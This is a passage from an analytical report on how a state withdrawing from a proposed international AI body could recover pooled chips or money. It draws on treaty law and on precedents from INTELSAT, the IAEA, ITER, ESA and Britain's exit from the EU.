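A government could instead claim that another member broke the charter first. Article 60 defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention doesn't permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If a founder of an AI body secretly trained a forbidden model, that would probably be a material breach.

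The remedies for a breach are narrow when a treaty has many parties. If all the other members agree, they can suspend or end the treaty with the offender, or end it for everyone. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other member acting alone can suspend the treaty for itself only if the breach radically changes every party's position. Secret training by one founder might well meet this test, since the others would have held back because they relied on a promise that the offender had broken. The United States could then stop paying and complying.

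It still couldn't remove the chips from the data centres. Suspension keeps the legal relationship in place, and in the meantime the parties must not do anything that would make it impossible to resume the treaty. Shipping the chips home looks like a clear example. If the members ended the treaty instead, article 70 would apply and completed transfers would stand. The International Law Commission left redress for the breach itself to the law of state responsibility. Under that law, a wronged member might win compensation from the state that broke the charter, but this would not give it title to the body's machines.

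A tribunal would probably be suspicious of such a claim in any case. The commission observed in its commentary that states which denounced treaties over a breach had often decided to leave for other reasons and were looking for a pretext. A government that had campaigned on leaving the body would struggle to dispel that suspicion. If it left without a valid ground, its departure would itself be a material breach.

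A contribution agreement between one state and the body is easier to end, because either side can terminate it if the other commits a material breach. If the body used a leased laboratory for forbidden work, the state could end the lease and recover the site. If the state had already transferred title, it would gain much less from terminating the agreement, unless the agreement had a reversion term.

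Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. A new government could argue that its predecessor joined when AI was a research tool and that AI is now the basis of national power. The commission set five conditions for this ground. The change must be fundamental and affect circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations "still to be performed".

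A state leaving an AI body would struggle to show that nobody foresaw the change, since states would found such a body because they expected AI to become much more powerful. MacAskill's draft, for example, sets a timetable that starts when AGI arrives. The last condition is a bigger obstacle for a state that wants property back, because an obligation to hand over chips is no longer "still to be performed" once the chips have arrived.

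An election would not be enough. Some members of the commission wanted to say explicitly that a mere change of government policy does not count. Others agreed that it normally doesn't, but saw a possible exception in an alliance that neither party could sensibly continue after one had switched sides. The commission left the point out because it believed its conditions would already stop a government from using a change of policy as an excuse. It also found that national courts had often accepted the principle but had always found a reason not to apply it. For treaties that a state can leave by notice, it expected the ground to be relevant "seldom or never".

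Unjust enrichment is the idea that someone who gains at another's expense without a legal basis should give the gain back. The Vienna Convention has no article on it. During drafting, several governments asked what should happen when a treaty ended after one side had performed its part and the other had received the benefit. The commission had some sympathy with this concern, but decided that a fair adjustment would depend too much on the facts of each case for a general rule. It left the matter to the duty to carry out treaties in good faith.

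The United States in the worked example could argue that it paid $5.2 billion for machines with a four-year life and is leaving with a year left. Even if a tribunal fully accepted this, the unused quarter would be worth only $1.3 billion. The other members would reply that the charter was the legal basis for the payment, that American researchers used the machines for three years, and that nobody made the United States leave. These replies seem stronger to the extent that the charter has rules about money but none on refunds. The American argument may still help in a negotiation, because the other members might pay to avoid a long dispute.

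### Charters that give nothing back

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is probably the closest existing parallel to a body that pools expensive hardware. Its members are the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Much of what they contribute is in kind, including components, materials and seconded staff. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), the organization can own property, and contributions in kind count as its own resources, which it may use solely for its purpose. Returning a component because the member that supplied it had withdrawn would be hard to reconcile with those terms.

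The withdrawal clause in the ITER agreement, article 26, has a similar effect. It lets any member except the host, Euratom, give notice once the agreement has been in force for ten years. Leaving doesn't reduce the member's contribution to the cost of construction, and a member that leaves while the reactor is operating must also pay its agreed share of the cost of dismantling it. A state that had built part of the reactor would therefore leave that part behind and still owe its share of these costs.

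The European Space Agency (ESA) has sites in several member countries, and its convention requires a departing state to compensate the agency for any loss of property on its territory, unless they make a special agreement that lets the agency go on using the property or working there. According to the text on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, such an agreement must settle how far the convention continues to apply. The state and the agency also decide together on any further obligations, and the state keeps the rights it acquired before it left.

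If the AI body in the worked example had a clause like ESA's, a departing American government would have to let the body go on using the $5 billion of hardware in the United States or compensate the body for losing it, including the part the United States had itself paid for.

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, likewise has no clause that returns contributions to a state that leaves. Under the convention, states that had contributed "in money or in kind" to the provisional council that preceded the laboratory, and had taken part in the council's work, gained the right to become members, but no claim on CERN's equipment if they later left.

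Smaller bodies' rules are sometimes more explicit. OpenWIS is an association in which national weather services develop shared software. Under the rules that follow its *Article 7.1*, a member that resigns receives no share of the association's funds and cannot reclaim dues it has paid. Such a clause mostly confirms the default rule, but it would also rule out an unjust enrichment argument, because the member accepted the loss when it joined.

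At EuroHPC, the European undertaking that buys supercomputers, hosting a machine can matter more than having helped to pay for it. EuroHPC owns its largest machines, and its founding regulation allows it to transfer an ageing one to the centre that houses it, which then pays the machine's remaining value. Another country that had helped to pay for a machine in Finland would have no similar way to acquire it after leaving.

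### Sharing out the assets when a body closes

Charters often provide for dividing a body's property if the body closes down, but a state that has already left gets no share, even if it contributed for decades. Under JAXA's Article XXV, which copies ESA's dissolution clause, any surplus goes to the states that are members at the time of dissolution, in proportion to what they have paid in. CERN's convention has the same rule.

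If an AI body depends heavily on one member, that member could receive far more by staying until the body closes than by withdrawing first. ESA dissolves automatically if it falls below five members, and an AI body might collapse soon after losing 52% of its funding. The worked example assumes that the body's assets are worth $2 billion after debts. If the members voted to close the body while the United States still belonged to it, a rule like ESA's would give the United States $1.04 billion. If the United States withdrew and the others then closed the body, they would divide the whole $2 billion, although they had paid less than half the cost. A government that expected its departure to cause the body to close should therefore try to negotiate a closure first.

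If the World Bank permanently stops lending within six months of a member's departure, the former member shares in the winding-up instead of receiving the usual payment for its shares. The Bank must first pay its creditors, and a majority of the governors, holding a majority of the votes, must then approve a distribution. Whatever remains goes to the members in proportion to their shareholdings.

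Closing the body usually requires other states' votes, though. Under Article 24 of the ITER agreement, all the parties must agree to end the project early, and they must allow time to shut the reactor down and secure the money to dismantle it. MacAskill's draft has no rule on closing the body early, but if closing it counted as a change to the treaty, the United States could not pass the change with only its 52% of the votes.

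### Charters that pay in money

Organizations whose charters give a departing member something tend to be run partly as businesses, with members holding shares. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the charter of its main lending arm, lets a member leave at any time by written notice, effective the day the Bank receives it. The Bank then buys back the member's shares at their book value on that day.

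The Bank makes no payment for the first six months. After that, it can withhold the money for as long as the government, its central bank or its agencies owe it anything as borrower or guarantor, and it can use the money to cover those debts. It can also demand some of the price back if loans outstanding when the member left later cause losses larger than its reserves for them. The International Monetary Fund also settles in money. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, it owes a departing member an amount equal to its quota (the member's subscription to the Fund), less what the member owes the Fund.

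INTELSAT, the satellite organization on which MacAskill modelled his proposal, is the better guide to an AI body because it owned expensive equipment that wore out. Under its *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), INTELSAT owned the satellites and everything else it acquired. Each member, or the telecommunications company it designated, held a financial interest equal to its percentage share times a valuation of the organization. A member could leave on three months' notice. It lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived but remained liable for its share of the capital needed for contracts that INTELSAT had specifically authorized before then.

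A companion treaty, the Operating Agreement, contained the formula. The Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998), the law by which Cyprus ratified the agreement, includes the English text. INTELSAT's board had three months after a member left to send it the calculation and proposed terms. Under article 7, the board started with the original cost of all the assets in INTELSAT's accounts. It subtracted amortization, the part of that cost already written off as the assets aged, and then loans and other debts. It then corrected for any over- or underpayment of "compensation for use of capital", the return INTELSAT paid members on the money they had invested. Under article 21, the departing member's payment was the result multiplied by its share.

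### INTELSAT's formula applied to the worked example

The AI body's hardware cost $10 billion. If the body writes it off in equal amounts over the four-year average life of an AI chip, it has written off $7.5 billion after three years. Suppose it also has $0.5 billion of debt and has paid its members the full return on their capital. The payment to the United States is then

($10 billion − $7.5 billion − $0.5 billion) × 52% = $1.04 billion.

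That is a fifth of the $5.2 billion the United States put in, and it comes as money. The board has no duty to offer machines, and the formula does not distinguish between hardware in the United States and elsewhere.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | Payment to the United States |
|---|---|
| None | $1.04 billion |
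| The body has no debt | $1.30 billion |
| The body writes the hardware off over six years | $2.34 billion |
| The body has never paid the members a return on their capital, due at 5% a year | about $1.49 billion |
| The withdrawal takes effect three months after the third anniversary | about $0.72 billion |
| The withdrawal takes effect a year after the third anniversary | Nothing |

The last two rows matter most for a new government, because the valuation date is the day the withdrawal takes effect. With INTELSAT's three-month notice period, a government that gave notice on the third anniversary would lose about $325 million while it waited. With twelve months' notice, the Vienna Convention's default and the period the United States had to give the WHO, the hardware's book value would be zero by the time the country was out. The machines might still be running, and might sell for a good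 price if chips were scarce, but the formula uses original cost rather than market price.

The formula could also leave out an AI body's most valuable asset, its trained model. It counts assets "as recorded in INTELSAT accounts", so it would include the model only to the extent that the body's accountants had recorded the cost of training as an asset. If they had treated training as a running expense, like salaries, a frontier model would add nothing to the American payment.

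INTELSAT's members did better under these rules than the $1.04 billion suggests, because INTELSAT charged for the use of its satellites, partly to pay members back as the equipment wore out. If the AI body had enough income to do the same, the United States would have received 52% of the $7.5 billion, or $3.9 billion, before it left. With the final payment, it would have recovered $4.94 billion of its $5.2 billion. A research body with no paying customers could not have made those earlier payments, but the formula would still deduct the full write-off. Copying INTELSAT's exit clause without its income would therefore give a departing member a much worse deal than INTELSAT did.

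The money would arrive over time. INTELSAT repaid a former member over about the same period as it repaid the capital of members that stayed, or sooner if the board chose, with interest at a rate the board set. It made these payments from revenue, after covering running costs, operating funds and the repayment of capital to the remaining members. In the worked example, this would mean roughly a year of instalments, if the body earned enough to pay them.

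A departing member could have to pay first. Suppose the AI body had authorized a $3 billion order for new chips shortly before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. Under INTELSAT's rules the United States would owe 52% of it, or $1.56 billion, which is more than its own payment. Article 21 treated such a contribution as capital that the organization would later repay, so the United States would in effect be lending money to a body it had left. The board could waive the obligation, but by then the United States would have no vote on the board.

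INTELSAT's shares also differed from those in MacAskill's plan because each member's share followed its use of the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%, and INTELSAT recalculated the shares every year. The 52% in the calculation assumes a fixed share. If shares in an AI body followed use, and a government that disliked the body ran few projects on its computers, that government's payment would shrink before it left.

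INTELSAT's early history also bears on MacAskill's alternative, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips. Under the interim arrangements of 1964, the participants owned the satellites in undivided shares, so each owned a percentage of every satellite. When the permanent treaty took effect in 1973, that property passed to the organization. Article 19 of the Operating Agreement set out what any participant that stayed out of the permanent body would get. INTELSAT would value its quota by the same formula, deduct what it owed and pay it in dollars or another convertible currency within ninety days of its accepting the figure. If it rejected the figure, the offer stood and INTELSAT set the money aside. So even states that had been part-owners of the satellites were to leave with a payment, while INTELSAT kept the satellites.

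## What happens to material and equipment that states give the IAEA?

People who want an international body for AI often cite the IAEA as a model. It is best known for inspecting nuclear plants, which their owners keep. Under a 1977 agreement, for example, the United States can remove a plant from the list open to inspectors and move its own material, according to *Application of Safeguards in the United States*, by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. But the IAEA's founders also meant it to hold uranium and plutonium that states handed over, so its charter, the Statute, contains unusually detailed rules for pooling a strategic asset.

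Those rules give a supplier that withdraws no right to recover what it has delivered. Suppliers have rarely needed such a right, because they kept their uranium at home until someone asked for it.

President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the United Nations in December 1953, partly to shrink the world's stockpiles of bomb material. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, describe the plan in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) as a way to move material from military to peaceful use. They expected most contributions to come from the few states that had nuclear material or large uranium resources. The negotiators therefore gave most of the power to the Board of Governors, where those states were sure to have seats, and less to the General Conference of all members. An AI body whose chips and models came mostly from one or two countries would face the same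 pressure to give its main contributors more power.

### Offering, delivering and mixing

Under Article IX.A of the IAEA Statute, a member may offer as much "special fissionable material" as it thinks advisable, on terms agreed with the agency. The term covers plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which can be used in reactors and, in the right form, in bombs. The member can choose to store the material itself or, if the IAEA agrees, in an IAEA depot.

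A member's offer normally lasts for one calendar year. Members tell the IAEA by 1 November what they will make available the next year, and they can change the quantity at any time with the Board's approval. If the IAEA asks for delivery while the offer stands, Article IX.D obliges the member to deliver without delay to the agency or to another member the agency names. "Making available" is therefore closer to a standing promise to supply than to a gift. The Statute has no rule on who holds title in the meantime, but nothing in it takes title away from the supplier.

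Once the IAEA has the material in its depots, the supplier loses most of its control. Article IX.H makes the agency responsible for protecting the material against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and the statute's article on staff specifies that "staff" includes guards. The agency must also spread its stocks so that no country or region holds a large amount. A supplier's uranium could therefore end up on another continent, and a government that seized a depot on its own soil would get only part of the pool.

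Under Article IX.J, a member cannot require the IAEA to keep the material it contributes separate, and it cannot choose the project that uses it. The Board decides how to use everything in the pool.

Material is much harder to recover once it is no longer stored separately. If the IAEA blends American and British uranium in one container, nobody can separate the two again. The United States could at most ask for an equal quantity of the same grade, or for a share of the mixture. Article IX.J doesn't itself transfer title, so a supplier might still argue that it owned a share. But by then the Board could have sent the mixture to a reactor in another country, and the supplier had accepted the Board's right to do so when it joined.

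Article X, which would cover a laboratory or a data centre, is a single sentence permitting members to make services, equipment and facilities available to the IAEA. It has no rules on custody, mixing or use, so a state that lent the IAEA a building would depend entirely on its contribution agreement.

Article XIII requires the Board to reimburse a supplier for whatever it furnishes, under an agreement between them, unless the two agree otherwise. Under Article XIV, the IAEA charges the members that receive materials and equipment and puts the proceeds in a separate fund, from which it pays suppliers. In effect, the agency works as a broker. The Statute has no provision for settling accounts with members that leave, and the founders had little reason to write one, because the IAEA pays suppliers around the time of delivery. INTELSAT, by contrast, held its members' capital for years, so it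 needed a formula for paying them out.

### Who can demand material back

Article XII allows the IAEA to take material back from a state that received help and broke the rules. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the recipient to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the recipient doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance, call for the return of materials and equipment, or both.

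A supplier cannot start this procedure to get its uranium back. Article XII also does not specify that returned material goes to the original supplier, who may have been paid for it.

In one narrow case, the IAEA must return material that a state has deposited with it. Reactors produce plutonium as they burn fuel, and a state with an IAEA-assisted project can extract it by chemical processing. Under Article XII.A.5, the state may keep what it needs for research or for reactors it has specified. To prevent stockpiling, the IAEA can require the state to deposit the excess with the agency, but must return it promptly when the state asks.

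A contributing state would want this kind of right because it can use it without a vote of the Board. But the right covers only surplus from a project, not material that a member has offered to the pool under Article IX. The returned plutonium also remains subject to the same conditions on peaceful use and inspection. And the Agency owes this duty to "the member or members concerned", so a state that had already withdrawn would have to argue that its project agreement preserved the right. A depositor unsure whether it will remain a member should ask for the material before it withdraws.

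### How little the suppliers handed over

On 11 May 1959 the IAEA made supply agreements with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The terms below come from the IAEA's *Texts of Three Agreements for the Supply of Materials to the Agency* (1959).

| Supplier | Uranium-235 offered | Price | How the promise ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 kg, plus as much as all other members offered before July 1960 | Published American domestic charges, with up to $50,000 worth a year free | After 20 years |
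| Soviet Union | 50 kg | Lowest international prices | One year after either side gives notice |
| United Kingdom | 20 kg | At least as good as for any other foreign customer | At the end of any year after 1960 in which Britain withdraws the offer |

Each government kept at home the uranium it had offered until the IAEA called for it. Excluding the American promise to match other offers, more than 98% of the total was in the United States. Article IX.H was meant to prevent this kind of concentration, but it didn't apply because it covers only material in the agency's possession.

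A supplier that changed its mind could therefore keep whatever it hadn't delivered. Britain and the Soviet Union could end their promises openly, within about a year. The American agreement had no provision for ending it early, but it left the price, form and delivery schedule of each shipment for later negotiation, so a reluctant administration could have delayed deliveries for a long time without clearly breaking the agreement.

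When material went back to a supplier, it was mainly for processing. Under the original American agreement, the United States would accept used fuel, extract what was still usable and, unless the parties agreed otherwise, give the IAEA that material or an equivalent amount. The IAEA's *An Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* (1974) deleted this clause and the pricing terms, and extended the agreement from 20 years to 55.

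*A Third Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* (IAEA, 2014) extended the term again, from 55 years to 95, shortly before it was due to expire, so the agreement should now last until about 2054. The agreement does not make US membership of the IAEA a condition, so if the United States withdrew, its promise to make uranium available would formally continue. The promise could be hard to enforce, though, because each delivery depends heavily on further agreement.

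The IAEA can take title to nuclear material for only an instant and never store it, as a small supply of reactor fuel to Jamaica shows. The University of the West Indies in Kingston runs a research reactor that used highly enriched uranium, and Jamaica wanted to convert it to low-enriched fuel, which is much harder to use in a weapon. Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Jamaica* (2014), which the United States also signed, the Americans would supply about 9 kg of uranium free of charge. When it reached Jamaica, title would pass from the United States to the IAEA and then "immediately and automatically" to Jamaica.

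The fuel also did not come out of the 5,000 kg that the United States had pledged, because the IAEA asked for it under a different clause of the 1959 agreement, one that covers exports by American suppliers.

The United States gave up title to the fuel but kept a good deal of control. Neither it nor Jamaica can move the fuel from the university without the other's consent, and it can be stored or reprocessed only under conditions that the United States, Jamaica and the IAEA all accept. The agreement remains in force as long as any of the material is in Jamaica, or until all three agree that it is no longer usable.

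The IAEA's *A Second Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation* (1980) governs American supplies generally. It requires American consent before a recipient passes the material on, reprocesses it or enriches it further. The agency also needs American consent to transfer material that the United States supplies for the agency's own use.

The 1980 amendment also gives the United States a right to demand material back, but only from recipient states without nuclear weapons and only after specified misconduct, such as exploding a nuclear device, refusing inspections or breaking the supply agreement. The United States could not use this right merely because a new government regretted the deal or because the country had left the IAEA. US bilateral nuclear agreements contain similar rights.

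Jamaica's old fuel did go back to the United States, which had supplied the uranium to Canada, where it was made into fuel. Under a 1984 agreement, Canada transferred the enriched uranium to the IAEA, which passed it on to Jamaica. After the reactor's conversion, about 1 kg of highly enriched uranium went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, Tabirian reported in *NS&D Monitor*, a trade newsletter. The governments arranged this together, and Jamaica received a new core that let its reactor keep running. The return therefore depended on a willing holder and a replacement, and a government leaving an AI body in anger would probably not offer one.

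### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA now has its own bank of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, a reserve for members that can't buy reactor fuel on the market. The bank's donors include the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

The host state agreement of 2015 sets out the bank's legal arrangements, and the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) brought it into Kazakh law. The IAEA pays for the uranium and has title to it. Kazakhstan provides a warehouse for the agency's exclusive use, along with electricity, heating and staff, for one euro a year. A Kazakh operator has day-to-day custody, but the IAEA can put its own locks and seals on its property.

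The agreement also bars Kazakhstan's government, legislature and courts from requisitioning, confiscating or expropriating the IAEA's property, whoever is holding it. Kazakhstan can send its own safety inspectors into the warehouse, and can enter without the agency's consent in an emergency, but these rights give it no claim to the uranium.

The donors gave money and the agency bought the uranium, so leaving the IAEA would not entitle a donor to any of the fuel. A donor could reclaim its money only if its grant gave it that right.

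Kazakhstan is in a much better position to recover what it contributed, because it kept the site and lent the use of it. The agreement runs for ten years from 31 January 2017 and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The deadline for the current term passed in January 2026. If neither side gave notice, the next chance to end the agreement this way is a decade later.

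The two sides can also end the agreement by consent, and either can end it on a year's notice after a material breach by the other. Kazakhstan's withdrawal from the IAEA is not listed as a ground for ending it. If the agreement ends, the IAEA has to move its uranium elsewhere, and Kazakhstan gets its warehouse back. The agency normally pays for the move, but Kazakhstan pays if its breach made the move necessary. A three-member arbitration panel settles disputes, including those about termination.

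### Withdrawing from the IAEA

Under Article XVIII.D of the Statute, members have been able to withdraw at any time since July 1962, five years after the Statute took effect. Before then, a member could leave only if it was unwilling to accept an amendment. A member withdraws by writing to the depositary government, the United States, which then informs the other members. There is no notice period.

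The IAEA's lack of a notice period would suit a departing government, since nobody could cancel the withdrawal during a year of waiting, as Biden did at the WHO. The five-year minimum would not suit the new government in the worked example, which wants to leave its AI body after three years. Under the IAEA's rule it would have to stay for two more, unless the members approved an amendment that it refused to accept. After five years, the first chips would be a year past their average life.

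Under Article XVIII.E, a state that withdraws must still honour its contracts for approved projects and pay its dues for the year in which it leaves. A state that had agreed to supply fuel for a particular reactor would still have to supply it. The article doesn't mention returning assets, so completed transfers stand under the general rule.

North Korea, a member since 1974, left in 1994 during a dispute with the IAEA over inspections of a small reactor. It had just removed the reactor's used fuel rods without letting inspectors record where each had been, which prevented them from checking whether it had diverted plutonium earlier. On 10 June the Board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid, according to the IAEA. On 13 June North Korea sent its notice of withdrawal to Warren Christopher, the US Secretary of State. In its letter, which the IAEA (1994) circulated to members,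 North Korea called the Board's resolution "unjust" and an attack on its sovereignty. The withdrawal took effect the same day, according to the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*.

North Korea also had a safeguards agreement, the separate treaty under which inspectors visited its plants. The IAEA held that the agreement remained binding after North Korea left the agency, but North Korea disagreed. The British government sided with the IAEA, and the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that leaving the agency did not affect the legality of those obligations (Hansard, 1994). The IAEA and North Korea then held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

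In the North Korean case, the IAEA and its remaining members took the view that a separate agreement can outlast membership. That view would help an AI body that wanted to keep using a leased laboratory, and also a former member whose contribution agreement promised the laboratory's return. The case doesn't test whether a departing member can recover property, because North Korea had been receiving assistance and already held the fuel rods. The IAEA had a strong legal position, but that did not give it access to them.

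### What Congress provided for an American departure

When the United States ratified the Statute in 1957, the Senate attached an understanding that every amendment would be submitted to it. The understanding also provided that the United States would not remain a member if the other members adopted an amendment the Senate had formally refused (*Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1957).

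A month later, Congress put a matching rule into domestic law, now section 2026 of title 22 (US Code, *Termination of authority and participation in Agency*, 2019). If the members adopt an amendment and the Senate votes to refuse it, the Senate notifies the President, and the authority for American participation under four other sections of the same law ends. A vote short of the two-thirds needed for consent would presumably count as a refusal, in which case 34 senators could end American participation against the wishes of the President and the House.

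Section 2026 can force a departure that the President opposes. This is almost the reverse of the NATO law, under which a President needs Congress in order to leave. Section 2026 would not by itself end membership under international law, because Article XVIII.D requires written notice. If the President refused to send that notice, the United States would remain a member and owe dues, but its officials would have lost most of their legal authority to take part.

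To allow an orderly exit, the section still lets the Secretary of State settle "obligations and commitments to the Agency already incurred" and pay salaries and travel costs. American representatives keep their powers for as long as it takes to settle matters arising from participation.

The Secretary's power concerns what the United States owes. The representatives' power is worded more broadly, and an administration could reasonably read it to cover a claim for property or payment. But that power is useful only if the United States has a claim to pursue. Section 2026 creates no right against the IAEA, and no domestic statute could do so on its own. Congress could usefully instruct negotiators, for example, not to agree to provide American chips to an AI body without a reversion term.

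Members have amended the Statute since 1957, notably to enlarge the Board, but the United States remained a member, so the section has never served as an exit procedure.

### Copying the IAEA's terms for AI assets

Storing contributions at home would help a departing state most. Suppose the United States, instead of paying for hardware outright, had offered the AI body $5.2 billion worth of chips on the terms of Article IX, and after several years the body had called for $2 billion worth. If the United States then left, it would still have the other $3.2 billion worth in its own buildings. If it had also signed contracts to supply $0.5 billion worth to approved projects, a clause like Article XVIII.E would require it to deliver those chips, leaving it with $2.7 billion worth. INTELSAT's formula gave it $1.04 billion in cash.

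The United States would find it much harder to recover the $2 billion worth of chips it had delivered. If the body had paid for them, as Article XIII assumes, the United States would have no fair complaint. If the United States had waived payment, it would be asking the body to return a gift.

A rule like Article IX.J would further weaken the United States' case. Chips carry serial numbers, so they can still be identified after being mixed in one data centre, unlike uranium after blending. But the United States would have agreed in advance that the body need not keep US chips separate and could assign them to any project. The body would have been within its rights if it had swapped or scrapped some of them. A state that wanted particular machines back would need a charter without this rule, or a contribution agreement that overrides it with an inventory and a duty to keep the machines separate.

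Letting states store pledged material at home puts the other members at a disadvantage. The IAEA's founders hoped to draw material out of weapons stockpiles, but in 1959 they had only promises, and almost all the uranium was still in American stores. An AI body built the same way would have trouble planning a training run that needed every member's chips at once, because any member might stop supplying them. The other members would therefore have good reason to insist on delivery and transfer of title to the body before they agreed to hold back their own programmes.

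## Has a departing state ever recovered strategic assets?

Some departing states have recovered strategic assets, mostly when the asset was already on their own soil and both sides had agreed terms. When the asset was abroad under someone else's control, departing states have usually been paid in instalments, refused an offer, or received nothing. Russia did get a Mars lander back from Italy, but the Europeans had a reason to cooperate because the lander contained parts that belonged to them.

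### Britain's settlement with the EU

Britain left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020 and followed their rules until the end of that year. Article 50 of the EU treaty, which governed both departures, requires the two sides to negotiate terms but has no rule about property. If they reach no agreement within two years and don't extend the deadline, membership ends anyway. The assets Britain recovered therefore depended on what its negotiators could get into the Withdrawal Agreement, and the results varied considerably.

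| Asset | Where it was | What Britain obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plutonium and enriched uranium | Britain | Title for whoever had the right to use the material, free of charge |
| Euratom inspectors' equipment | Britain | Title, in return for its book value |
| Capital in the European Investment Bank | Luxembourg | €3.5 billion over twelve years, without interest or a share of profits |
| Galileo satellite navigation system | In orbit and at ground sites | Nothing |
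| JET fusion machine | Britain | Nothing new, since Britain had owned it since 1999 |

### Nuclear material and equipment

Under article 86 of its founding treaty, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use in its member states, whoever paid for them. Article 87 gives the lawful holder an unlimited right to use and consume the material. A British power company could therefore buy fuel and burn it much as an owner would. Euratom's ownership mainly gave it a legal basis for supervising trade and storage.

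Britain has the world's largest stockpile of civil plutonium, about 140 tonnes, at Sellafield in north-west England. Article 83 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) ended Euratom's title to material in Britain when the transition period finished, and transferred that title to whoever had the right to use the material.

A German company with uranium at a British plant also became its owner, so the article did not favour the British state or British companies as such. Euratom kept most of its old powers over that uranium. It could require the company to deposit the uranium in a store open to European supervision, and the company needed the German government's permission to export it to a non-EU country. The article covers only material in Britain, so it gave British companies no title to uranium in France.

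Britain was in a strong position on this point because the material was already in its territory and the users had nearly all the benefits of ownership. Euratom gave up a title it could hardly have enforced once its inspectors had left.

An AI charter could copy the Euratom arrangement by giving the body title to every chip and giving the laboratory that holds a chip an unlimited right to use it. If the United States then withdrew on terms like article 83, laboratories on American soil would become the owners of the chips they held. An American laboratory with chips in a Japanese data centre would not become the owner of those chips.

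Euratom also owned equipment that its inspectors used in British plants. Article 84 made this British property, but Britain had to pay the value recorded in the EU's consolidated accounts for 2020. The article gave Britain no credit for having helped to buy the equipment as a member. Britain also had to run its own inspection system, as effective as the one it was leaving. Under article 85, it kept ultimate responsibility for spent fuel and radioactive waste that it had produced, even if the waste was in an EU country.

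A clause like article 84 might suit both sides of an AI body. In the worked example, the hardware in the United States cost $5 billion and has lost three-quarters of its book value, so the United States would pay $1.25 billion for it. If the charter also had INTELSAT's formula, the body would owe the United States $1.04 billion, and the United States would keep all the hardware for a net payment of $210 million.

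The other members would lose nothing in book value. They would have the machines abroad, worth another $1.25 billion, and the $210 million, less the body's debt of $0.5 billion, for a total of $0.96 billion, exactly 48% of the body's net assets. But they would lose the use of half their computing power, and if chips were scarce, they could not replace it at book value.

### The bank capital

Britain is recovering its money from the European Investment Bank (EIB) more slowly. The bank lends for infrastructure and other projects, and only EU states can be members. Each member pays in a small part of its share of the capital and promises the rest in case the bank needs it. According to the EIB, Britain had paid in €3.5 billion and promised another €35.7 billion, together about 16% of the bank's capital.

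Article 150 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* obliges the bank to repay the €3.5 billion in twelve yearly instalments. The first eleven are €300 million each, starting in October 2020, and the last is €195.9 million in October 2031. By December 2026 seven had fallen due, totalling €2.1 billion. The bank pays no interest, so if Britain could have earned 3% a year on the money, the twelve payments were worth about €3.0 billion when the first fell due.

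The bank also keeps all its accumulated profits. In early 2019 a House of Lords committee objected in its *Brexit* report on the bank that Britain would receive no share of them, and no interest or dividends, which could amount to €7.6 billion. On that figure, Britain recovered less than a third of what it might have claimed as an ordinary shareholder. Britain would have received far more under the World Bank's rule, which pays a departing member the book value of its shares.

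Some of those profits replaced the paid-in capital Britain had contributed. The *Decision of the Board of Governors of the European Investment Bank* converted reserves into paid-in capital and credited it to the remaining members in proportion to their shares.

Britain remains liable for its share of any losses on loans and investments that the bank approved before Britain left. The ceiling on this liability started at Britain's whole former stake, €39.2 billion, and falls once enough of the old loans have been repaid. If Britain owes anything for these losses, the bank can first deduct it from the instalments it has yet to pay Britain.

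Britain also lost some of the benefits of membership before it left. The bank lent €7 billion to 54 British projects in 2016, the year of the referendum, but only €932 million to 10 projects in 2018, according to the UK Parliament report. A state that has given notice to leave an AI body might similarly see its researchers' share of computing time shrink while it is still paying dues.

### Galileo

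Britain recovered nothing for its contributions to Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, when it left the EU. It had paid through the EU budget, and the regulation governing the programme gave the EU ownership of everything created or developed under it. Britain therefore had no title to any satellite or part of one.

The dispute began over access to Galileo, which has an encrypted signal for governments. In January 2018 the European Commission wrote to the British government that it could not share the most sensitive information about the system with a country about to leave the EU. According to an official quoted by PoliticsHome, the Commission argued in the letter that sharing would "irretrievably compromise the integrity of certain elements of these systems" for years after the departure.

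The British government had "strong objections" to the exclusion and threatened to ask for its money back, according to *UK to demand EU repayment in Brexit satellite row* (2018). Newspapers put the possible claim at £1 billion, and the programme had cost €10 billion.

Britain had no reversion term to support the claim. The Withdrawal Agreement provides no refund and allows the EU to exclude Britain from "sensitive" programmes. The chair of Parliament's European Scrutiny Committee later asked a defence minister why the government had accepted the exclusion term. In late 2018 Theresa May, then Prime Minister, stopped seeking access to the secure signal and promised to explore a British alternative, which the government dropped in 2020.

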